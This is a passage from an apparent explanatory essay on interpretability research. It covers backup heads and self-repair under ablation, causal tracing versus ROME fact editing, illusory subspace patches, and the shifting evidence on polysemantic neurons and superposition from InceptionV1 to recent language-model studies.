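Part of it was also simple arithmetic. Before the output, a transformer divides the residual stream by a number S that measures its overall size. Removing a head usually makes the stream smaller, so S falls to S′ and everything that remains counts for more:

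change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

If the logit is 15, the head contributes 0.5, and S/S′ is 1.02, the logit changes by 0.30 − 0.51 = −0.21. That is less than half of the expected loss of 0.5, although no other component behaves differently. Rushing and Nanda estimate very roughly that this rescaling offsets 30 per cent of a head's direct effect on average. They write that they first assumed the models were repairing themselves intentionally. They also found that backup name movers sometimes copy names in ordinary text with nothing ablated, so "backup" describes what these heads do on one kind of sentence.

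Two papers from 2026 further separate compensation from effects that look like it. *Every Ablation Is a Dose* (2026) argues that much of the apparent repair comes from heads that already oppose other heads in the intact model. If a researcher removes a head, the head opposing it has less to oppose, so the output falls by less than she expected. In *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found similar opposition between whole layers. In five of seven model families, each layer tended to cancel part of the previous layer's output, with an average cosine similarity of about −0.2. Even −0.1 is about three standard deviations from what would be expected if the layers' real outputs were paired at random. But GPT-2 was one of the two families without the pattern, so this cancellation between layers can't account for the original backup heads.

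Some of the repair occurs because other components take over from the ablated heads. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) ablated ten heads that retrieve the answer in GPT-2 XL and measured a repair of 0.97 logits. Of this, 0.51 came from other components contributing more, and the rest came from weaker suppression by heads that normally suppress the answer. With twenty or more heads ablated, the increased contributions were at least twice as large as the reduction in suppression.

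As a result, a small ablation effect is no longer good evidence that a component does little. In the case of the sentiment neuron, nobody knew whether other neurons had taken over, but researchers can now look for such replacements. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked the heads of GPT-2 small by how much each one matters after the main name movers are removed. Its ranking placed a known backup head above a randomly chosen other head 94 per cent of the time, compared with 60 per cent for a ranking based on ablating each head in the intact model. If the researcher with the cats and cars ablates her neuron and accuracy hardly changes, she should check whether other neurons have changed their activity before concluding that it was unimportant.

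### Where a fact is and where to change it

Causal tracing is a method for locating facts in a language model. In one example, a model given the prompt "The Space Needle is in the city of" assigned "Seattle" a probability of 0.923. That probability dropped to 0.001 when researchers added random noise to the tokens of the landmark's name. They then restored the original activations at one position and a few neighbouring layers at a time. If the probability of "Seattle" recovers, those activations carry information about the fact.

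Kevin Meng and colleagues, who developed causal tracing, found the largest average effects in fairly early MLP blocks. They used this result to decide where to apply ROME, their technique for changing a fact with a small edit to one block's weights. The edits worked well, and a natural explanation was that tracing had located the facts.

If causal tracing shows where a model stores facts, the facts it locates in a given layer should be the easiest to edit there. Hase, Bansal and colleagues tested this in *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), using 652 facts known to GPT-J, a model with 28 layers. They scored each edit by how much of the possible increase in the new answer's probability it achieved. At layer 6, where the ROME editing method is normally applied to this model, the correlation between tracing results and edit success was −0.13. In most other layers it was close to zero.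 Layer choice alone explained 94.7 per cent of the variation in success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8 per cent.

Those percentages are limited by how little ROME's scores varied between facts, which meant no measure of location could have explained much. ROME scored 99 per cent on average at layer 6 and above 96 per cent at every other layer tested except the last. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across all these conditions, the choice of layer explained 58.5 per cent of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 points even though much of the variation was still unexplained. Tracing helped most when the edit had to produce the right answer from a prompt with noise in it, which is the situation that tracing creates.

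Hase and colleagues took this to mean that tracing where a model carries information about a fact is a different problem from finding where a change of weights will best alter the answer. Many layers may be able to supply a fact even though only some do, so an edit in one layer can override what the others contribute. They admit that this is a little surprising, because swapping a transformer's layers usually ruins its performance, which suggests that it matters where information enters.

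Researchers had to give up an assumption that many earlier studies had relied on, that a successful edit confirms where a fact is stored. They did not have to withdraw any tracing results or stop using ROME. Meng and colleagues had compared tracing with editing across layers, but they averaged over facts. Two averages can peak in the same layers even if one measure doesn't predict the other for individual facts. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* prompted further work on the reverse inference, from a successful edit to a location, including *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?* (2025).

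### Patching through a dormant pathway

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) describes a mechanism by which activation patching along a single direction can change a model's answer as intended even though the direction doesn't represent the feature being studied. This kind of patching replaces only the part of an activation that lies along the direction. If the model then answers as though a feature of the input had changed, the direction seems to represent that feature.

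Their counterexample is a network with three hidden neurons that returns whatever number x it receives:

h = (x, 0, x)

y = 0 × h₁ + 2 × h₂ + 1 × h₃

The third neuron carries the signal. The first also holds x but isn't connected to the output. The second is connected to the output, but its activation is always 0. Suppose a researcher runs the network on 1 and patches in activations from a run on 5, but only along the direction halfway between the first two neurons. The hidden layer changes from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1), and the output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5. She would see the same output if she had found the feature, but her patch didn't change the third neuron, which carries it. The difference between the two runs came from the first neuron and reached the output through the second.

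This could happen in real MLP blocks too. In GPT-2 small, a block has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activation space have no effect on the rest of the model. The team returned to the names task and searched for directions that represent which of the two names comes first, both in the MLP block of layer 8 and in the residual stream just after it. Earlier work had found that this MLP block plays little part in the task. The table shows what share of the model's preference for the right name each patch removed. A share above 100 per cent means the model prefers the wrong name on average.

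| Location | Patching everything | Patching the direction found | The same direction without its disconnected part |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP block, layer 8 | −8% | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| Residual stream after layer 8 | 123.6% | 140.7% | 127.5% |

In the residual stream, the three results are similar, as they should be for a direction that the model uses. In the MLP block, patching one direction has a large effect although patching the whole block has almost none, and most of the effect depends on a part of the direction that can't influence the output by itself. When the team replaced the block's weights with random numbers, they still found a direction there, and its effect was even stronger. Successful patching in such a block is therefore very weak evidence that the block learned the feature.

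The same thing happened with facts in GPT-2 XL. The team found a direction in an MLP block that changed the model's answer about a landmark, but the effect vanished when they removed the direction's disconnected part or patched the whole block. They also showed that ROME's edits in layers 20 to 35 are close to this kind of intervention. This gives a reason for Hase and colleagues' finding that an edit can succeed in a layer where tracing doesn't locate the fact.

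Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), who developed the search method, replied within two months in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They first object that the test can reject a genuine direction. Everyone agrees that the third neuron in the toy network is genuine. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching with this vector changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5.

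That loss, however, occurs because the vector is too short. Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1, which Wu and colleagues say makes the problem worse. In fact, the rescaled vector (0, 2, 1)/√5 changes the output by 4/√5 × √5 = 4, which gives the full 5, so the genuine direction passes. The misleading direction also passes, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling leaves the same vector. The toy network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer can matter. We can't use it to tell whether the test works in larger networks.

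Wu and colleagues have a better case on the choice of measure. Patching the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2 per cent of cases, which they would describe as finding nothing. Their own attempt gave 4 per cent for the MLP block and 70 per cent for the residual stream, so the two teams agree about the data. Wu and colleagues point out that a patch can remove half the model's preference without changing any answer, for example by lowering a probability from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues answer that circuits often spread a signal over several components, and that three components with an effect like this one would reliably change the answer.

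The reply also objects that, in the experiment on facts, the team fitted each direction to a single pair of facts and so was almost certain to find one that swapped the answers. The objection is fair, but it doesn't apply to the names task, where the team tested its directions on new names and sentences.

The two groups still disagree about the word "illusion". Wu and colleagues regard the MLP directions as real facts about how the network's representations are arranged. Makelov and colleagues concede that rotating the toy network's hidden layer makes the misleading direction look like the genuine one. But they still think it more likely that the block is uninvolved than that it contains two strong signals that cancel almost exactly, especially since their argument implies that such a direction exists in nearly every MLP block between two communicating components. The experiment with random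 weights supports their view, as does the 2025 theorem of Sutter and colleagues that a flexible enough search can make interventions succeed on almost any network. A dormant pathway might also explain why steering changed planned rhymes in models where patching found no reliance on a plan.

### Why some beliefs survived

Researchers were right to keep the linear view of features after the Othello probes failed, because it had independent support from word vectors and other networks. The only support for the labels "black" and "white" was that people describe boards that way. When the two conflicted, it made more sense to drop the labels, and doing so led to interventions that worked.

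The belief that ablation measures importance had no comparable support. It assumed that the rest of the network would behave as before after an ablation, and researchers found that it didn't. Dropout was a possible explanation, since backup heads might appear only in models trained with it. This was a legitimate proposal because it predicted that models trained without dropout would lack backup heads. When that prediction failed, the belief about ablation had to change.

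The successful subspace patch in the layer 8 MLP block is a reason to revise the rule that a successful patch locates a feature, because a block with random weights allows the same success. For the same reason, the patch doesn't justify revising the account of the names circuit, which gave that block almost no role. Similarly, the tracing results and the edits in fact-editing research are both still valid, but the inference from one to the other fails.

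Researchers could have found much of this when the surprising results first appeared. The Othello error rates already pointed to colour, and relabelling the squares required only new probes. Anyone could have worked out on paper what rescaling the residual stream would do. Meng and colleagues had the tools to compare tracing with editing fact by fact, and randomizing one MLP block takes seconds.

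The decisive check is easier to name in hindsight, though. In October 2022, a researcher puzzled by the linear probes could also have suspected that the probes had too little training data, that the representation was spread over several moves, or that the linear view itself was wrong. She had good reason to call the case undecided, but no good basis for predicting the outcome. Even a careful researcher in 2023 could have said little more about ablation than that it was an unreliable measure, because researchers did not separate the repair in a model like GPT-2 XL into takeover and weakened suppression until 2026.

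## Neurons that respond to several unrelated things, 2017 to 2026

Interpretability researchers have changed their minds twice about whether single neurons are worth studying. Both times, the evidence included a neuron that responds to both cats and cars, and a circuit that a small team found in 2019 and took to be an example of a general pattern.

### One neuron and one circuit

One neuron in InceptionV1, an image classifier trained on the ImageNet photo collection, responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Chris Olah and others discussed it in a 2017 article on visualising neurons, and Olah and colleagues returned to it in *Zoom In*. To see whether the cat and car features have something in common, they used feature visualisation, in which a program adjusts an image's pixels step by step to make a neuron as active as possible. The resulting images contained cats' eyes and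 whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts, and the team concluded that the neuron was not responding to any subtle shared property.

Neurons that respond to several unrelated things make circuits hard to interpret. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections, and researchers can't tell from the weight which of them matter.

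Olah and colleagues based their explanation on a circuit in the same network. A neuron in one layer detects cars from windows at the top of its field of view and wheels at the bottom. It feeds a number of neurons in the next layer that seem mainly to detect other things, especially dogs, rather than another dedicated car detector. The network already had a clean car neuron, so the mixing didn't look like a failure to tell cars from dogs. The team called this mixing superposition and suggested that it saves neurons. Later layers can still distinguish cars from dogs as long as the two rarely appear together.

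In 2020, a careful reader could be nearly certain that some neurons respond to mixtures of unrelated things, because she could look at the pictures herself. She had much less reason to believe in superposition, the idea that networks in general pack unrelated features together to save space. "Zoom In" shows one circuit that fits this idea, in which a car neuron connects to many dog neurons, but the team had spent thousands of hours looking at neurons. If such a pattern arises by accident in one circuit out of a thousand, and the team had looked at a thousand, they would have had a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one by accident. The discovery would then favour superposition by at most 1.6 to 1. InceptionV1 also has a great many dog neurons, because it has to distinguish about a hundred kinds of dog, so even a car neuron with random connections to the next layer would reach many of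 them.

The team could have run a better test by looking in later layers for something that recovers the information about cars, which should exist if the network stores that information among the dog neurons. They did label their claims speculative, and compared them with three claims Theodor Schwann made about cells in 1839, one of which turned out to be badly wrong.

### Two features in one number

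Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, asked whether training can produce superposition at all. They invented the features themselves, so they always knew the right answer. Each feature xᵢ is absent (zero) most of the time and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. A small network has to squeeze n features into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then recover them:

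h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and b is a list of adjustable constants. Each column of W is the direction that represents one feature in the network.

The smallest case has two features, x₁ and x₂, and one number, h, to represent them. The network can use h for the first feature and ignore the second, or it can set W = [1, −1], so that h = x₁ − x₂. A positive h then means the first feature is present, and a negative h means the second is.

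| Features (x₁, x₂) | h | Recovered | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.8, 0) | 0.8 | (0.8, 0) | 0 |
| (0, 0.6) | −0.6 | (0, 0.6) | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.6) | 0.2 | (0.2, 0) | 0.72 |

The network recovers either feature perfectly when it appears alone, and fails only when both appear together. Elhage and colleagues call this kind of error interference. If each feature is present with probability p, independently of the other, the average errors are

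- both features share the number: p²/3
- the second feature is dropped and the network guesses its average: p/3 − p²/4

If both features are always present, sharing is four times worse. Sharing and not sharing do equally well when p is 4/7. If each feature appears one time in a hundred, sharing is about a hundred times better, because the features almost never appear together. This benefit requires the ReLU, since a purely linear network never gains by storing more features than it has dimensions.

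The networks that the team trained behaved in this way. As features became rarer, a network would switch abruptly from ignoring a feature, or giving it a dimension of its own, to storing it in superposition. The team measured each feature's share of a dimension by

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²

where Ŵᵢ is feature i's direction scaled to length 1. In the example above each feature gets 1/(1 + 1), or half a dimension. Five equally common features in two dimensions formed a regular pentagon, with 2/5 of a dimension each. The team suspected that this neat geometry was partly peculiar to the toy.

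The hidden numbers so far are not really neurons, because no single number in h is special. One could rotate h and undo the rotation in the next set of weights without changing the network's output. When the team also applied a ReLU to h, this was no longer possible, and features began to line up with neurons. When features were common, each neuron represented one of them, and when they were rare, features shared neurons. In between, a network could have both kinds of neuron, and the features that mattered most to its loss tended to get their own. Many shared neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for others, so they would seem to respond to one feature at their strongest activations and to several at weaker ones. Researchers had seen the same pattern in language models, though almost any account would predict that weak activations are more mixed than strong ones.

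"Toy Models of Superposition" (2022) showed that training can produce superposition, but it gave little evidence about whether large networks rely on it, because the team had built in the rare, independent features that make superposition useful. Suppose a reader had given even odds that training could produce superposition, and a 60 per cent chance that, if it could, large networks relied on it. Her overall confidence that large networks relied on it was then 30 per cent. The paper made the first claim nearly certain, so her overall confidence should have risen to about 60 per cent. Elhage and colleagues wrote that it was very unclear what would carry over to real networks.

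The theory also led Elhage and colleagues to a testable prediction that language models called mixtures of experts would have less superposition. These models divide their neurons into blocks called experts and use only a few blocks for each token, so they can have many more neurons for the same amount of computing.

### A median score of zero

If features overlap, researchers can use a sparse autoencoder to look for their directions. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, tried this on a one-layer transformer with 512 neurons. One neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. The team trained autoencoders with dictionaries of between 512 and 131,072 entries and studied one with 4,096 entries most closely.

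One member of the team then scored neurons and dictionary features for interpretability without knowing which was which. The examples were spread evenly across the whole range of activation strengths, because many neurons seem to respond to only one thing if one sees just their strongest activations. The scale ran to 14, with scores above 8 counting as quite interpretable. The median feature scored 12 and the median neuron scored 0, meaning that the annotator could not even form a hypothesis about it. In an automated test, a language model used descriptions of features and neurons to predict which tokens each makes more likely. It was right 74 per cent of the time for features and 58 per cent for neurons, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

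In the same year, an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found that only about 1.7 per cent of neurons in a language model were interpretable, even by its most generous measure. Much of the field turned to autoencoders.

The scores are good evidence that the neurons of this small model were hard to interpret. A single annotator, who was also an author, scored 162 features and neurons. The features did not just reflect patterns in the text, as many do in autoencoders trained on random transformers. When the team shuffled the model's weights, it got mostly features for single tokens, along with some it could not interpret. Replacing the MLP block's activations with the dictionary's reconstructions preserved 79 per cent of the block's contribution to predicting text.

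But low scores for neurons are weak evidence of superposition, and Bricken and colleagues themselves give the reason. Imagine a model with one neuron, which is either on or off, and four equally common features, A to D, that never occur together. Each feature calls for a different next token. The average loss, in natural logarithms, is

- neuron on for A only: ¾ × ln 3 ≈ 0.82
- neuron on for A and B: ln 2 ≈ 0.69

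In the first case the model predicts the token with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its prediction among three tokens. In the second it always splits its prediction between two, which is better on average. Training therefore favours the mixed neuron, even though the model has not stored more features than it has dimensions. The team had also trained models in which only one neuron could be active at a time. This eliminated superposition, but the neurons were still polysemantic.

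Superposition can also occur without polysemantic neurons, because a network can store more features than dimensions in its residual stream, which has no neurons. Anyone who took a polysemantic neuron as a sign of superposition conflated the claim that a neuron responds to several unrelated things with the claim that a network stores more features than it has dimensions.

### Sparse circuits made of neurons

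Another reason to avoid neurons was that, in earlier comparisons, circuits built from them needed far more parts than circuits built from dictionary features. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, traced much of the difference to which numbers those comparisons had used to represent neurons. An MLP block computes its neurons' activations, then uses a further set of weights to mix them into the vector that it adds to the residual stream. The earlier comparisons had used the entries of that vector instead of the neurons' activations. No nonlinear function acts on those entries separately, so there is no reason for features to line up with them.

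The team tested this on Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model, with sentences such as "The secretaries near the cars", which should continue with "have" and not "has". Let m be the model's preference for the right verb, measured as a difference in logits. To test a circuit, they replaced everything outside it with average activations and calculated

faithfulness = (m_circuit − m_empty) / (m_model − m_empty)

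where m_empty is the preference when everything has been replaced. If the whole model prefers "have" by 4, the empty circuit by 0 and the chosen neurons by 3.8, the faithfulness is 0.95. The team also ablated the circuit and kept the rest, which should destroy the preference.

Circuits built from activations were about a hundred times smaller than circuits built from the blocks' outputs. A less noisy estimate of each neuron's effect closed the remaining gap with autoencoders. About 200 of the model's hundreds of thousands of neurons were then enough for nearly perfect scores on both tests. In a harder task, which required going from a city to its state and then to the state's capital, small groups of neurons carried out the separate steps, and changing them changed the model's answer.

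So the finding that circuits made of neurons are large was mostly a product of the method, and researchers were right to drop it. But a small circuit can still be hard to read, because each of the 200 neurons could have several other functions that play no part in sentences about secretaries. Arora and colleagues show that neurons are an efficient unit for tracing this behaviour, but this leaves open whether a person can say what each one does.

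### A second look at InceptionV1

Cammarata, who co-wrote *Zoom In* and now works at the interpretability company Goodfire, gave a much broader answer in October 2026. He writes that the car circuit, which he and Olah found in 2019, is the only one of its kind he has ever seen. They had assumed that later neurons recovered the car information from the dog neurons, but he now reports that nothing uses that combination. As far as he knows, nobody has published a second circuit with the right structure.

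This is a strong objection because the original account depends on a later neuron recovering the car. If none does, the dog neurons are not storing the car in any useful sense. Cammarata instead proposes that the circuit shows ordinary generalisation and composition.

The cat-and-car neuron also has a new interpretation. *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article, reports that Cammarata now thinks the neuron responds to a V shape that cats and cars share. *Zoom In*, which he co-wrote, had denied that they shared any such property. The new interpretation can be tested, because it predicts that a plain V on a blank background should activate the neuron and that a cat's face with its V-shaped parts covered should not. It also has to explain why the neuron responds to cat legs. Without such tests, readers are left with two confident, conflicting interpretations of the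 same neuron.

Cammarata's most impressive evidence comes from a set of retrained networks. In the original InceptionV1, almost no neurons in the last layer were easy to interpret. He attributes this to architectural flaws that overloaded the later layers, and says weak interpretability tools made the problem worse. After he applied architectural improvements that are now standard, without changing the network's size or training data, he found 99 to 100 per cent of that layer's neurons easy to interpret.

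He then trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller versions stood for broader categories. A small network might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one had separate neurons for many kinds of car. This counts against the idea that a shortage of neurons by itself makes networks combine unrelated features, since the smallest versions should then have had the most mixed neurons. Few of the earlier arguments were tested this well. The result doesn't fully explain the original network, though, because a change that removes mixed neurons may be unrelated to what first caused them.

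Cammarata retrained the original architecture, which again produced messy later layers. He watched the neurons that were hardest to interpret as they developed, and describes them as growing outwards into neighbouring concepts, a process he calls recursive generalisation. One neuron in a language model began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the end result would think the neuron had two unrelated meanings.

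The "diy" example is convincing, but the idea could be stretched to explain almost any combination of meanings, because enough intermediate steps can connect almost any two concepts. Cats on car bonnets, for example, connect cats to cars. To test the idea, Cammarata could show colleagues a neuron halfway through training and ask them to pick its later meanings from a list that also includes those of other neurons. If they did no better than chance, the growth would look natural only in hindsight.

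### Ninety per cent of what

Cammarata also estimates how many neurons are understandable in Qwen3-32B, an open language model. He counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately and calls each a pole. About 90 per cent of poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. Another 7 per cent or so have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. He reports similar results for models with up to trillions of parameters.

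This need not contradict the 1.7 per cent and the median of zero, because the studies counted different things. A neuron that is positive for cats and negative for cars would count as polysemantic under the older method but as a pair of clean poles under the new one. The figure also depends on how far into the weak activations one looks. Cammarata mentions a Titanic neuron that also activates weakly for sea voyages in general and the steam engines of the period. He acknowledges that whether this is one job or several depends on who is counting, calls the audits preliminary, and explains that he included a number mainly because early readers felt lost without one.

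Better tools account for some of the change. The Titanic neuron seemed to respond to unrelated things because the tool analyzed only the preceding text, but the neuron was often detecting that the next word would be "boat".

*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper from Goodfire that Cammarata co-wrote, offers more systematic measurements. The team studied Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. When they switched off the weakest 92.2 per cent of the experts' activations on each pass, the model's loss rose by only 2.9 per cent. If the model hardly uses weak activations, their messiness matters less, which partly answers Bricken and colleagues' case for scoring the whole range. But a rare, important behaviour could still depend on weak activations and barely affect the average loss.

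The team then traced which earlier components drive each neuron and which later ones use its output, and grouped these patterns into modes. Most neurons had a single mode or one that far outweighed the rest. For instance, one neuron for Colorado had a rare second mode for tornadoes. The team concedes that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and wrote descriptions of them, which a judge model had to put to use.

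- *Detection.* Given a description, the judge could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 per cent accuracy.
- *Simulation.* The judge predicted a neuron's activation token by token. Putting these predictions in place of an ablated neuron undid 73 per cent of the damage that could be undone, for strong activations.
- *Writing.* From the descriptions, it was possible to write text that activated neurons more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens.

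Detection is the easiest of the three tests, because random text is usually unrelated to the description. Suppose a neuron is strongly active in one passage out of a thousand, and the judge is right 95 per cent of the time both for passages where it is strongly active and for those where it isn't. In ordinary text, the judge would raise more than 50 false alarms for every passage it correctly identified. The simulation result is stronger evidence, since a vague description isn't enough to predict the activation at each token. The writing test is also hard to pass with a wrong description, unless the agents could try many texts and keep the best.

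All three results need to be compared with results for directions that are not neurons, because even arbitrary directions can seem meaningful, as they did in BERT. Tigges and colleagues include random-direction baselines in their analysis of what neurons compute, and these are more relevant to the paper's thesis than the 95 per cent figure. If random mixtures of neurons had equally few modes, the small number of modes would come from the method rather than from anything special about neurons.

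### What a neuron adds

A neuron in a transformer always adds the same vector to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. Shone and Dunlap (2026), at Anthropic, therefore studied what that vector contributes to the output, as well as what activates the neuron, in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. In the cases they sampled, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once about 1 per cent of the time or less.

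One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct is active in a text about password cracking and in one about the Gospels. The subjects are unrelated, but the neuron makes the token "John" more likely in both, first for the program John the Ripper and then for the writer of the fourth Gospel. An automated description of when the neuron is active didn't mention John.

Whether the John neuron counts as polysemantic depends on the definition. Ablating it would probably affect answers about both the software and the Gospel, so it might well be polysemantic by the standard of Barez and colleagues, but it has one meaning by Shone and Dunlap's. Their 1 per cent figure therefore can't refute the older observation that neurons respond to unrelated inputs. It shows that many such neurons have an output that explains why they respond to that mixture of inputs.

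They also found that making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but that these neurons mostly stood for related concepts. A fact can therefore be spread over many neurons and still be readable. Shone and Dunlap (2026) report in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that neurons chosen for their meaning detect harmful text better than keyword searches do, though usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. These neurons also steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods do. Neurons need no extra training, so they may be worth using even if the dispute over how cleanly each one stands for a single concept is never settled.

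The four main figures come from different networks and different questions:

| Source | Network | What counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricken and colleagues | One-layer transformer | One consistent meaning across weak and strong activations | Median neuron scored 0 out of 14 |
| Cammarata | Qwen3-32B | One main job for each pole, allowing related offshoots | About 90 per cent |
| Tigges and colleagues | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | Few distinct roles in circuits | Most neurons have one role or one dominant role |
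| Shone and Dunlap | Models including Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Two unrelated concepts in the output at once | About 1 per cent of sampled cases or fewer |

The table can't establish a trend because the network, the tools and the criterion all changed between the first row and the last. To separate their effects, researchers would have to score the old and new models by the same criteria, either the old ones or the new ones.

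### The critics

The essay drew a lot of attention, and *Media Monitor* reports three sceptical reactions. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch and said it doesn't make the underlying problems any easier. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but didn't think it changed the larger picture significantly. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the inner workings of the best models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic impression.

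Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent are compatible, because labelling a neuron is a very small part of explaining a network. ARC could describe several neurons in its 432-parameter network without understanding the whole network. Someone with a correct label for every neuron in Qwen3-32B would still have to explain how the neurons combine. Cammarata agrees that how much combinations of neurons matter is an open question, and that some readers have taken his claims too far.

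Potts's remark applies better to the essay than to the work that followed. In October the claims about language models rested largely on preliminary audits. By the end of November the evidence included ablations, simulations and a separate study from Anthropic.

The most detailed criticism concerns how typical the Goodfire model is. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep on each token to stay within the same 2.9 per cent rise in loss. Seventeen were dense models, which use all their neurons for every token. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 per cent in the smallest model to 21.5 per cent in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The number rose in all four dense families, though in one by a factor of only 1.4.

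For the model that Goodfire tested, the share of neurons kept depends on which neurons are counted. Tigges and colleagues kept 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the chosen experts, or 7.8 per cent. They did not prune another expert, which is active on every token. inneratom-ai included that expert and found that the model keeps about 18 per cent of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule, or 12 per cent if all the neurons are ranked together.

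These corrections are useful, but they concern sparsity more than what each neuron means. A larger model may use more neurons per token because it responds to more features of the text, even if each neuron is still perfectly readable. But one shouldn't quote 92.2 per cent as a fact about language models in general, because dense models seem to be a good deal less sparse. Elhage and colleagues predicted in 2022 that mixtures of experts would have less superposition, so a clean result in such a model is roughly what one would expect from the superposition theory and can't count heavily against it.

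The critics found another possible reason why neurons in experts look selective. A component called the router chooses which experts process each token. If it sends an expert mostly similar tokens, that expert's neurons will look selective regardless of what they compute. In two mixture-of-experts models, neurons looked almost as selective when a standard clustering method, rather than the router, grouped the tokens. The critics have not run this check on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, where the choice of expert depends much less on the token itself, so the explanation may not apply there.

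### Superposition in the stream

Researchers can accept that neurons are readable and still believe that networks use superposition. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that well-trained transformers close to full capacity do compress features in superposition, but in the residual stream, not the neurons.

The first half is plausible because the 36,864 neurons in GPT-2 small's 12 MLP blocks write to a stream of only 768 dimensions. If most of these neurons contribute something distinct, their directions have to overlap. The toy model that applies no nonlinear function to its hidden numbers is also closer to the stream than to a layer of neurons, so the mathematics of 2022 may describe the stream better than it describes the cat-and-car neuron.

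Linsefors gives four reasons for the second half. Superposition everywhere would cause too much interference. Compression is more necessary in the stream than in the neurons. Correcting the errors probably wouldn't justify the network resources required. A Goodfire method that splits a model's weights into subcomponents yielded fewer active subcomponents in the MLP blocks than there are neurons.

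Two random directions in 768 dimensions typically have a cosine of about 0.036, positive or negative. If a hundred features of strength 1 are active at once, their combined interference on any other feature is typically √100 × 0.036, or 0.36. A network can tolerate that when it reads the residual stream once and filters out small values. If the neurons also computed with overlapping features, each layer would add errors to those from the layer before.

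Elhage and colleagues showed that neurons can compute in superposition. Computing the absolute value of one number exactly takes two neurons, but their network with 40 neurons handled more than 40 numbers when nonzero values were rare enough. Linsefors currently believes that the drawbacks of this arrangement usually outweigh its benefits in a large transformer, but nobody has measured those drawbacks in a real model.

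### How far to trust the reversal

One circuit in an image classifier and the low scores of neurons in a one-layer model don't show that researchers must untangle a large language model before they can study it, though a researcher might have inferred this in 2023. The circuit lacked the later neurons that the interpretation required, the unfavourable comparisons used the wrong numbers, and by December 2026 teams at three organisations had found neurons that researchers can use directly.

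She has less reason to adopt the opposite view, that networks are already clean. That view is as general as the one it replaces, and some of the evidence for it has the same weaknesses. Cammarata again relies partly on his own judgement of what belongs together, and the people who set the thresholds for the 90 per cent figure already favoured one answer. The studies are also not independent of one another. The essay and the companion paper share an author and an employer, and two of the teams, Arora and colleagues and Shone and Dunlap, worked with versions of the same Llama model.

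The newer work is also better in some ways. It includes interventions, covers many more neurons, and tests the idea of packing on retrained versions of InceptionV1, where the results could have supported it. A researcher who was misled by one circuit in 2020 shouldn't conclude that all evidence about neurons is equally poor.

How far she should move depends mostly on a number that is easy to overlook. Suppose that in 2023 she was 75 per cent confident that neurons in large models are mostly tangled. She then learns that AI agents can write good descriptions of them. If neurons are clean, she would expect this with a probability of 80 per cent. If they are tangled, it depends on how often agents can write equally good descriptions of directions that have no meaning of their own:

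| Chance of good descriptions if neurons are tangled | Her confidence that they are tangled |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 16 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 43 per cent |
| 80 per cent | 75 per cent |

Random directions give her an estimate of the first column. The most useful next study would therefore mix neurons with random directions and draw examples from both weak and strong activations. The annotators should have no stake in the answer and shouldn't know which examples come from neurons and which from random directions. The study should also include neurons from the old one-layer model, so that the zero from 2023 and the 90 per cent from 2026 can be compared on the same scale. inneratom-ai has announced a labelling study to test the 90 per cent figure.

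## Repeating a finding with other seeds, datasets and teams

A blind comparison of neurons and random directions would still be a single study, so its result might hold for networks in general or only for the network, texts and annotators it used. Repeating the study can separate these possibilities if the repeat changes the right thing. If the researcher with the cats and cars sorts the same photographs again, she will get the same sheet, because the network's arithmetic hasn't changed. New photographs would show whether the mixture came from the old collection. A network trained from another seed, the number that determines its random starting weights, would show whether the mixture came from one training run. Having a colleague sort the pictures would show whether it came from her own way of sorting them.

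### One neuron, three meanings

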